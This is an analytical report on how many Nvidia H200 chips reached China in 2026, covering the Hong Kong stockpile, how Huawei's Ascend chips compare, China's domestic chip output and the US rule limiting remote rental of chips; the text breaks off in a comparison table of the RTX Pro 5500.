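Authorised sales probably brought only a few tens of thousands of H200s into mainland China in 2026. Neither government has published a count, nor has Nvidia. The estimate rests on press reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia's revenue suggests a ceiling of roughly 120,000.

Much larger numbers circulated during the year because reports counted the chips at different points on their way to a Chinese data centre. Approval from Beijing or an export licence from Washington does not guarantee that any chips will be bought or shipped. Nvidia can record a sale when a server maker takes delivery, perhaps weeks before the final user does. Chips that leave the United States can also stop in Hong Kong and never reach the mainland.

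### Approvals without deliveries, January to May

The first reported approvals came on 28 January, two weeks after customs had reportedly refused the chip. Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say* cites three people who said China had approved a first batch. Two of them said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and that officials had approved the purchases during Jensen Huang's visit to China that week. Other companies had joined a queue for approval, but it was unclear how many would get it or how officials were choosing.

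An even split would have given each of the three companies more than 130,000 chips. But the approvals meant only that Beijing was willing in principle to let them buy. Officials were still working out the terms, and customers reportedly found the attached conditions too restrictive to act on.

The reported approvals had little effect in the following months. In February Nvidia had no revenue from the H200 in China. In mid-March Huang said the company was restarting production because it had American licences for many Chinese customers. But Nvidia disclosed in a May filing that it had shipped no Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 26 April, compared with $4.6 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Nearly four months after the reported approvals, the company still told investors it did not know whether China would let any H200s in.

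President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in May had no immediate effect on deliveries. That month, around ten Chinese companies had American clearance to buy the H200 but had received none, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story. Trump said after the summit that something could happen on the H200, and the first shipments followed by July. The meeting may have helped, but there is no direct evidence of this. The Information's sources linked Beijing's July plan for limited purchases to China's shortage of AI chips.

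### The first shipments

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". He also called the quantity "trivial", Quaggin reported for the South China Morning Post. Her account of his testimony covers Hong Kong as well as the mainland, which matters given Reuters' later reporting on Hong Kong.

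Kessler had a reason to stress how few chips had gone to China, since members of the committee were criticising his department for licensing them. But he also said the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, so members had some way to check his claim.

Nvidia's results are consistent with his testimony. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 July, 12 days after the hearing. At $27,000 per chip, the H200's share of less than 1% would be at most about 33,000 chips. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) estimates that Nvidia takes in roughly a billion dollars of data-centre revenue a day, so the H200s it shipped to China in three months were worth less than one day's sales.

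The first report of a sizeable delivery to the mainland came in August. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At $27,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $540 million. Nvidia could have recorded the sales in the quarter that ended on 26 July, the following quarter, or both.

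The two companies reportedly received 10,000 chips each, about a tenth of the largest American allowance. The numbers may match because officials set one figure for every large buyer, or because the sources were rounding.

The same Financial Times report said Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. That was 25 times as many as ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received.

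### The chips in Hong Kong

In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. Beijing was still withholding approval for imports on a large scale. The full story, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), gives different sourcing for each claim:

- Two people gave the figure of 600,000.
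- Three people said China had let some chips into the mainland in recent months.
- One of those people said several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.
- Three people said small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not specify how many.

Nvidia, the NDRC, MIIT and four Chinese technology companies did not respond to Reuters' questions. The story does not identify the owner of the chips in Hong Kong.

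Hong Kong would have struggled to run 600,000 H200s, which together could draw 420 megawatts, more than 70% of the territory's data-centre capacity. This makes it more believable that most of them were in storage.

If both Reuters and Kessler were right, nearly all the chips arrived in Hong Kong in less than four months. On 14 July, Kessler described exports to both the mainland and Hong Kong as trivial. To build up a stock of 600,000 by 5 November, Nvidia or its customers would have had to bring in more than 5,000 chips a day on average. That is possible, especially if the 500,000 chips Nvidia was reportedly holding in August made up most of the stock, but it would have been a very fast change at a time when Beijing was letting in only small quantities.

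### $2.4 billion, then a halt

On 17 November Kress told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. This was at least 2.7 times the previous quarter's figure, but about half of what Nvidia had shipped to China in the spring quarter of 2025. The Chinese sales made up 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in total data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

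Kress then said that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". According to Reuters, she did not explain why or say whether the halt would be permanent.

### The counts side by side

The table lists the year's figures in order, with the stage each one describes. Nvidia disclosed its sales in dollars, so the two chip counts marked with an asterisk are conversions at $27,000 per chip.

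| Date or period | Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Approved by Beijing, with conditions | More than 400,000 for three companies | Reuters |
| Quarter to 26 April | Shipped to China | None | Nvidia |
| By 11 May | Licensed by Washington | 879,868, including AMD chips | House committee records |
| 8 July | Planned Chinese approvals | Possibly under 200,000 | The Information |
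| 14 July | Shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong | "Very few" | Kessler, in Quaggin |
| Quarter to 26 July | Sold to customers based in China | Under 33,000* | Nvidia |
| 19 August | Delivered to the mainland | About 20,000 for two companies | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware |
| 19 August | Held by Nvidia | About 500,000 | Financial Times, in Tom's Hardware |
| Quarter to 25 October | Sold to China | About 89,000* | Kress, in Reuters |
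| Early November | Stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Reuters, in AsiaOne |
| Early November | Delivered to the mainland | About 10,000 each for several companies | Reuters, in AsiaOne |

Adding these rows together would count many chips more than once. The chips that several companies had received by November, for example, probably include those that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August.

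### Why don't the sales match the stock in Hong Kong?

At $27,000 each, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia's disclosed sales for the two quarters came to less than $3.3 billion. The difference is too large for a lower price to explain. To sell all 600,000 chips for that amount, Nvidia would have had to charge no more than about $5,500 each, a fifth of the reported price.

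The simplest explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the stock, since moving its own chips to a warehouse in Hong Kong wouldn't count as selling them. The Financial Times had already described Nvidia as holding about 500,000 H200s in August. Nvidia also reportedly had 700,000 H200s and GH200s in December 2025. Subtracting the roughly 120,000 that it could have sold to China by late October leaves about 580,000, close to the number in Hong Kong. This is only a rough check, because it ignores any H200s that Nvidia sold to other countries or made during the year.

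Nvidia's balance sheet neither confirms nor rules this out, because it has no separate line for the H200. Total inventories rose from $21.4 billion in January to $31.6 billion in late July. If each H200 had cost a hypothetical $10,000 to make, 500,000 of them would account for $5 billion, about a sixth of the July total. But Kress said inventory had grown because Nvidia was preparing to launch Vera Rubin.

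The 25% American tariff makes it harder to believe that Nvidia sent so many unsold chips to Hong Kong, because the importer pays it before the chips leave for China and cannot reclaim it. At a declared value of $27,000 per chip, the tariff on 600,000 chips would have been about $4 billion, more than all of Nvidia's disclosed H200 sales to China. A lower declared value would reduce the tariff, but the total would still be large for chips that Beijing might never let in.

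Nvidia could have avoided the tariff by shipping the chips directly from Taiwan to Hong Kong, but that route does not qualify for the easier licence review. If the chips took the licensed route, either someone paid a large tariff in advance, or customers had committed to buying more chips than Nvidia had yet recorded as sales.

Customers could have made such a commitment without owning the chips. A buyer might sign a contract or pay a deposit, and complete the purchase only when China allows the import. Until then, Nvidia would keep the chips on its books even though they were meant for a particular buyer. Reuters' description of the stock as "awaiting shipment" fits this arrangement, but also fits chips that Nvidia sent to Hong Kong in the hope of finding buyers.

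Timing could explain a smaller part of the gap. Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October, about a week and a half before Reuters' report, so the $2.4 billion would not include sales made in between. But Nvidia is unlikely to have sold $16 billion worth of chips in those few days, and on 17 November Kress did not mention any large sale after the quarter ended.

Sales through other companies could matter more. Nvidia assigns revenue to regions by the headquarters of its direct customer, which is often a distributor or server maker. If Kress calculated the China figure the same way, it would leave out H200s that reached Chinese buyers through Taiwanese or American server makers. But she was describing licensed sales to China, and a licence names the Chinese buyer, so Nvidia should know where those chips were going. She probably did not leave out most of them.

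The $2.4 billion may also include products other than the H200. Kress referred to "licensed Hopper data center products", which could include the H20 and the GH200. Washington has licensed the H20 since August 2025. If part of the money came from other products, Nvidia sold fewer than 89,000 H200s, which would widen the gap.

The number of chips also depends on the price, though not enough to close the gap. An early Financial Times report about ByteDance gave a price of $20,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 chips. At $33,750 ($27,000 plus the full tariff), it would buy about 71,000.

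Finally, 600,000 may be too high. Washington had licensed 879,868 chips by 11 May, and at least 300,000 of them were AMD's, so no more than about 580,000 were Nvidia's. Later approvals raised that limit. Reuters reported in July that a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms had received permission to buy Nvidia and AMD chips. Even so, such a large share of the licensed chips seems unlikely to have gone to Hong Kong when buyers did not have permission to bring them into the mainland. Reuters' two sources may have been describing all the chips that Nvidia had set aside for China, including some stored elsewhere.

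### How many crossed the border?

The lowest credible figure for the mainland is about 20,000, the number that ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received by August. Reuters' November report of 10,000 chips each for "several" companies suggests a total of 30,000 to 60,000, if "several" means three to six. That estimate depends on one person's account, but three people confirmed that some chips had entered, and the Financial Times had independently reported 10,000 each for two of the buyers.

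Nvidia's revenue gives a looser upper limit. Its sales over the two quarters were equivalent to about 120,000 chips at $27,000 each, or up to about 165,000 at $20,000. Probably far fewer reached the mainland, because Beijing had not approved large imports by early November. Tens of thousands of the chips Nvidia had sold may therefore have been in Hong Kong as part of the 600,000.

The limit does not apply to H200s that Chinese companies obtained outside Nvidia's licensed sales. Smugglers and other intermediaries brought in some of these chips, and nobody has a reliable count of how many.

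Even 60,000 would be less than a sixth of the 400,000 that Beijing reportedly approved in January, and less than a third of the 200,000 mentioned in July. Companies could use somewhat more chips than reached the mainland, because they could also use some H200s in Hong Kong remotely. None of the reports gives a number for those.

### Why did Nvidia stop?

Kress's statement that shipments had stopped was more important news than the November forecast, which left licensed Hopper sales to China out of the next quarter. Nvidia could leave such sales out of a forecast and still make them. In August it had also assumed no revenue from data-centre chip sales to China, and then sold $2.4 billion of them. Those sales made up almost a third of the $7.8 billion by which its total revenue exceeded the midpoint of its forecast.

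The stock in Hong Kong may explain why Nvidia stopped shipping. If 600,000 chips were already waiting there and Beijing was admitting them in small batches, Nvidia had little to gain by sending more. Any new shipment would mean another round of testing and another tariff payment. The halt would then be a result of China's limits, even if Beijing had not asked for it. This would also explain why some chips kept entering the mainland from Hong Kong after Nvidia stopped shipping.

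There is little sign that Washington caused the halt by suspending licences or warning Nvidia about them. A BIS spokesperson's quoted response to the release of the licensing records later that week defended the department's handling of H200 licences and did not mention a suspension. Bloomberg's story on the halt, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), also treated Nvidia as still having American permission.

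Nvidia may also have had commercial reasons. H200 sales to China were less profitable than its other business, and customers elsewhere wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply. These are good reasons not to make more H200s, but they don't explain why Nvidia would stop selling those it had already made.

Harvey Jones, whom Nvidia had just appointed as its first chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". He could have meant either government's policies, or both. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before the earnings call, but there is no evidence that his departure caused the halt.

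The halt leaves open what will happen to the chips in Hong Kong. If Chinese companies own them or can still complete their purchases, Beijing could let them into the mainland without Nvidia shipping more chips. If they still belong to Nvidia and the halt covers them, Nvidia will have to keep them in storage or find buyers in other countries.

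## Could Chinese chips replace the H200?

By late 2026 Chinese chips could do much of the work of running AI models, but they were a poor substitute for the H200 for training the largest ones. Huawei's newest chips have about half the H200's processing speed and less mature software, and the company can't make enough of them. Chinese chipmakers still sold far more than in 2025, and they would probably have sold nearly as much without Beijing's limits on the H200.

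### Huawei's chips beside the H200

In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped more AI chips in China than the next four Chinese suppliers combined, so the table compares the H200 with Huawei's Ascend range. The speed and memory figures are makers' specifications, not test results. The Ascend 950 figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, and most of the figures for the older 910C come from TrendForce.

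| Chip | Trillion calculations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8-bit, about 990 at 16-bit | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | About $27,000, reported |
| Ascend 910C | About 800 at 16-bit | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | – |
| Ascend 950PR | About 1,000 at 8-bit | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | $7,200 to $16,000, reported |
| Ascend 950DT | About 1,000 at 8-bit | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | About $20,000, assumed by Epoch AI |

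The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor but different memory. The PR went into mass production in the spring, but the DT was barely available by the end of the year. The first cluster built on the DT started operating in November and serves customers abroad, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. The project cost about $150 million, which would buy at most 7,500 chips at Epoch AI's assumed price.

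Reported prices for the 950PR differ by about a factor of two. *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), a Reuters story on the site of Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, gives 50,000 yuan (about $7,200) with ordinary memory and 70,000 yuan with faster HBM. Tom's Hardware reports 111,000 yuan (about $16,000) for Huawei's Atlas 350, a card that contains the chip. Compared with an H200, the chip provides almost twice as much 8-bit processing speed per dollar at the lowest price, but about 15% less at the highest. The Atlas 350 also falls short of the chip's planned specifications, with 112 GB of memory and, according to TrendForce, 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth.

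DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, McGuire reports in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). This is the only test result here that doesn't come from a manufacturer. Based on its specifications, the 910C should have about 80% of the H100's performance, so the result was about a quarter lower than expected. The gap with the H200 should be at least as wide, because the H200 has the same processor as the H100 and faster memory.

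### Why training is harder to move

Training a leading model splits one calculation across tens of thousands of chips. Each chip works on its part, then exchanges results with the others before the next step. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, so a cluster can be much slower than the combined speed of its chips.

Huawei has put much of its effort into the links between chips, which Epoch AI considers the company's most competitive area. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips so that all of them can communicate at full speed at once, while H200s come in modules of eight. The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed for 8,192 chips, and Huawei advertises a link speed of 2 TB/s for each, compared with 900 GB/s for the H200.

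However, the 2 TB/s is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with the shared network, and Huawei does not guarantee that speed between any two chips. The design puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system. Data moving between groups passes through several shared connections, any of which may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the system. The machine it exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full size, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展*.

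Huawei was also deploying and testing a much larger cluster, with 256,000 Ascend 950 cards, according to its press release *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). The release gives no results from training a model on the cluster.

Large clusters also break down more often. A single failed chip can stop a training run, forcing the developer to restart from the last saved copy of the model. If each chip failed once every five years on average (an invented figure), a cluster of 10,000 H200s would have a chip failure about every four hours. Matching that cluster's processing speed would take about 20,000 Ascend 950s, and one of those would fail about every two hours, even if they were as reliable as H200s. The extra switches, cables and optical parts needed to connect them can fail too.

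The third difficulty is software, which determines how much of a chip's speed a program can use. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Nvidia has improved its CUDA software for years with the help of leading AI companies, whose heavy use of its chips exposes faults. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and has been tested much less in this way. A developer who switches from Nvidia has to adapt and retest code, and also work out whether the model, the software or the chips caused a failed run. On a training run that lasts weeks, each mistake can waste days of computing time.

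DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. That was before the Ascend 950 went on sale, so newer chips might do better. But it is hard to blame the failure on inexperience, because one of China's best AI developers was working with the chip's maker.

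Huawei has since made switching easier. Earlier Ascend chips organised calculations differently from Nvidia's, but the 950 adds support for the method CUDA uses. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code so that customers can fix problems themselves. In September it said 5,270 developers were active on its AI chips each month, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI thinks more use could improve the software and attract more users, but that this process is at an early stage. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) drew the same distinction in July between the number of Chinese chips in use and the work they did.

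### Why inference is easier

A trained model can run on a small group of chips. To serve more people, an operator starts more copies, and if one fails, the others keep running. The software also does less, because it produces answers without updating the model's weights. Huawei's cloud business said in April 2025 that it had adapted its Ascend service to more than 160 outside models, including DeepSeek's, 华尔街见闻 reports.

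Huawei designed its two new chips for different stages of inference. The 950PR suits the first stage, when the model processes the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of calculation but puts less strain on memory. The 950DT has faster memory, so it is better for generating the answer, when the chip must read the model's weights again for every token.

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB at one byte per weight. Reading all of it, which a chip must do once per token when serving a single user, takes about 44 milliseconds on a 950PR, 18 on a 950DT and 15 on an H200. That limits the three chips to about 23, 57 and 69 tokens per second, respectively. The 950DT is fairly close to the H200 at generating text, and at Epoch AI's assumed price it has slightly more memory bandwidth per dollar.

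Huawei's large systems also suit "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token. An operator can spread the parts of the model, called experts, over many chips, so each chip has less to store and compute. Most messages between the chips are then tiny, so the speed of each link matters less.

Chinese internet companies seem to hold a similar view of what the chips are good for. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR after customer tests went well, two people told Reuters in March. Both companies also wanted the H200, which Beijing's July plan would have let them use only for training.

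### How many chips can China make?

Three estimates for Huawei in 2025 agree closely. Epoch AI puts production at 800,000 Ascend chips, SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to The Decoder, and the market research firm IDC counted 812,000 shipped. IDC's total for all Chinese makers was about 1.65 million, 华尔街见闻 reports. JP Morgan's estimate for Huawei was lower, at 600,000 to 650,000 large dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The bank expected 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, according to 3DTested. But it counted only dies made in China, and Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million made by TSMC in Taiwan.

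Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026. It estimated how much memory, the part in shortest supply, Huawei could get from each source, then calculated how many chips that would equip. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of the year, so Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach that total. This is plausible because Huawei didn't plan to start full shipments of the 950PR until the second half.

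The table converts Epoch AI's estimate into H200 equivalents by dividing each Ascend chip's processing speed by the H200's. It uses 8-bit speeds for the 950 (1,000 ÷ 1,979) and 16-bit speeds for the 910C (800 ÷ 989), which does not support 8-bit calculations directly.

| Chip and source of memory | Number of chips | H200s per chip | H200 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, with slower memory than HBM | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
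| 910C, with stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.809 | 348,000 |
| 950DT, with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT, with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 888,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which have the same processing speed as H200s. By memory bandwidth, the 1.5 million chips equal about 800,000 H200s. If all of them performed a quarter below expectations in use, as the 910C did in DeepSeek's assessment, the total by processing speed would be about 670,000 H200s. The estimate of smuggled memory is especially uncertain, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

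Huawei's expected production for 2026 therefore had roughly three to four times the computing power of the 200,000 H200s in Beijing's reported July plan. But the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong had between two-thirds and nine-tenths as much computing power as that production. By keeping them out, Beijing gave up computing power that Chinese factories could not quickly replace.

Manufacturing yield, the share of dies that work, is one reason for this. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, gets substantially fewer good dies from each silicon wafer than TSMC does at a similar level of technology, according to Tom's Hardware. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model:

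yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, the yield would be only 18% for a 665 mm² die, about the size of those in the 910C, and 35% for a 400 mm² die, about the size of those in the 950. This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, although each one has less room for processing circuits. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of work on the wafer to the finished chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

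SMIC may no longer be the main obstacle, though. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Huawei would need at most 20,000 to make millions of dies.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to get. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends in the estimate have Chinese HBM. Half of the 1.5 million are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory because Huawei could not get enough HBM.

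Output will depend more on CXMT once the stockpile is gone. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei has to share that supply with Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, not much more than it made in 2026 with foreign memory.

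### Market shares and sales in 2026

Nvidia remained the largest single supplier of AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, but its share had fallen to 34% while Huawei's had reached 28%. These figures come from an IDC report seen by Reuters and summarised in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). They count the number of chips shipped, regardless of how powerful each chip is.

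| Supplier | 2025 | Share | First half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head, owned by Alibaba | 265,000 | 7% | – | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | – | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% | – | 4% |

IDC's figure of 678,000 for Nvidia is hard to reconcile with the company's own statements. Nvidia had sold at most about 33,000 H200s to China by late July, and Huang said Nvidia's share there had "dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the 678,000 must have been other Nvidia products, or chips that reached China without a licensed sale by Nvidia. Huang may have meant only the advanced chips that Nvidia itself sold there.

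Chinese chipmakers' sales grew quickly. Huawei expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, which cites the Financial Times. Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months more than doubled to 9.5 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), with a profit of 3.7 billion yuan. Hygon's revenue rose 58% to 15 billion yuan. MetaX expected its revenue to at least double and forecast a profit after a loss the year before, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026).

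Cambricon's inventory grew from 8.2 billion yuan in June to 11.7 billion in September, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. 凤凰网 interprets this as a sign that Cambricon was securing supplies for future deliveries. If its chips take as long to make as Huawei's, Cambricon would need a lot of unfinished stock to grow quickly. But the balance of customers' advance payments fell from 188 million to 141 million yuan over the same three months, so weaker orders are also possible. The company is targeting revenue of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom*. To reach that, its revenue would have to keep roughly doubling every year.

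### Did the purchase limits cause these gains?

Much of the shift to Chinese chips came before the H200 limits. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the market before American export controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). IDC put Nvidia's share at 55% in 2025. The H200 limits can't explain this decline, because it happened before Washington allowed sales of the chip to China. However, Huang and IDC may define the market differently, and Beijing was already discouraging purchases of the H20 in the second half of 2025. Huawei's shipments also rose by about 60% that year, from SemiAnalysis' estimate of 507,000 in 2024.

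The limits probably did affect market shares in 2026. If all 400,000 H200s that Beijing reportedly approved in January had arrived by June, and Chinese chipmakers had still sold the same number of chips, Nvidia's share would have been about 45% instead of 34%, and Huawei's about 24% instead of 28%. This probably overstates the limits' effect, since American licences were also slow to arrive in those months.

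Huawei could not make enough chips for its customers. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, describes the company's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up". If Huawei was selling every chip it could make, keeping out the H200 could not have increased the number it sold, though it could have let Huawei charge more or given it larger orders to show to suppliers and banks. The limits may have mattered more to smaller chipmakers with stock to sell. Cambricon's growing inventory would be consistent with this if much of it was finished chips.

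According to MERICS, Beijing also told technology companies and data centres to buy chips from Huawei and Cambricon. This would have helped both companies even if H200 imports had been unrestricted. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) lists American restrictions, Beijing's promotion of Chinese chips and the need for import approval as causes of Nvidia's decline. Sales figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

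The limits could have a larger effect on software, though that effect would take longer to appear. In January, officials reportedly told companies to buy H200s only when necessary. Huawei sent out samples of the 950PR the same month, so those companies had a strong reason to test it properly. But the people who told Reuters about ByteDance's and Alibaba's plans said the companies were interested because the new chip responded faster and worked better with CUDA.

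## Where else did Chinese companies get computing power?

Apart from Chinese-made chips, companies in China had three alternatives to officially imported H200s in 2026. They rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which was probably the largest of the three sources until the US government restricted such rentals in November. They ordered millions of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, though Nvidia could supply only a small fraction of them. Some bought H200s on the unofficial market, where a server cost up to four times what Nvidia had planned to charge for the chips inside it.

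### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, for example, and train a model on them over the internet. Beijing's import limits don't affect this, because the chips never enter China. The company can also rent Blackwell chips, which it could not legally buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

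Renting was lawful because American export rules covered the chips but not their remote use. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The licensing rule for companies headquartered in China, explained in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), required ByteDance to get American permission before putting its own H200s in a Malaysian data centre, but allowed it to rent the same chips from a company that was not Chinese.

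There are few figures for the size of this market. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $27,000 per chip, that would buy about 440,000 H200s. The number could be lower, since some of the money may have been spent on other equipment and some deals may not have been completed. According to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, some of the chips may also have gone to China itself, which would have been illegal, and American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed.

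But Megaspeed was only one supplier, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, so others must have provided any capacity added since. Together, Chinese companies could plausibly have rented the equivalent of several hundred thousand H200s, though this is a guess based largely on one company's reported deals.

### What Washington changed in November

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule to restrict this kind of renting. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS will review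 applications case by case.

The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the score BIS uses to compare chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note. An H200 scores 15,832, so the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Data centres that share work over a network count together. A data centre could therefore still rent a few hundred H200s to Chinese customers without a licence, but not the tens of thousands needed to train a leading model.

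The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after it has received its chips. However, it exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, so ByteDance and Alibaba could keep using rented chips for these systems. Beijing's July plan for the H200 would have done nearly the opposite by keeping Chinese customers' data off the chips.

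A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the data centre has Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these five countries unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it. Data centres already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS made "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements, so operators can't be sure that BIS will treat all past renting as lawful.

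Because of the 90 days, the rule probably took away little of the computing power that Chinese companies were already renting in 2026. But suppliers were becoming more cautious even before BIS acted. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, which suggests that some partners were renting about half or more of their capacity to Chinese companies. After the announcement, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). By 26 November, Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had reportedly received instructions to suspend shipments to all of the five countries except Brazil, according to *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026).

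### Millions of orders for a weaker card

In September 2026 Nvidia launched the RTX Pro 5500, a Blackwell graphics card designed for professional desktop computers rather than large data centres. On 20 October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards, worth over $35 billion (published by BNN Bloomberg as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026).

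Dividing $35 billion by three million cards gives about $11,700 per card, which is consistent with the price of about $11,400 that Reuters' sources gave.

HardverFokusz.hu's Hungarian article *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) describes the card as weaker than the H200 and reports that it has 84 GB of memory and as many processing cores as Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card. A card that Nvidia can sell freely to China should have a TPP below the American control threshold of 4,800, which is about 30% of the H200's score.

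| | H200 | RTX Pro 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $27,000 | About $11,400 |
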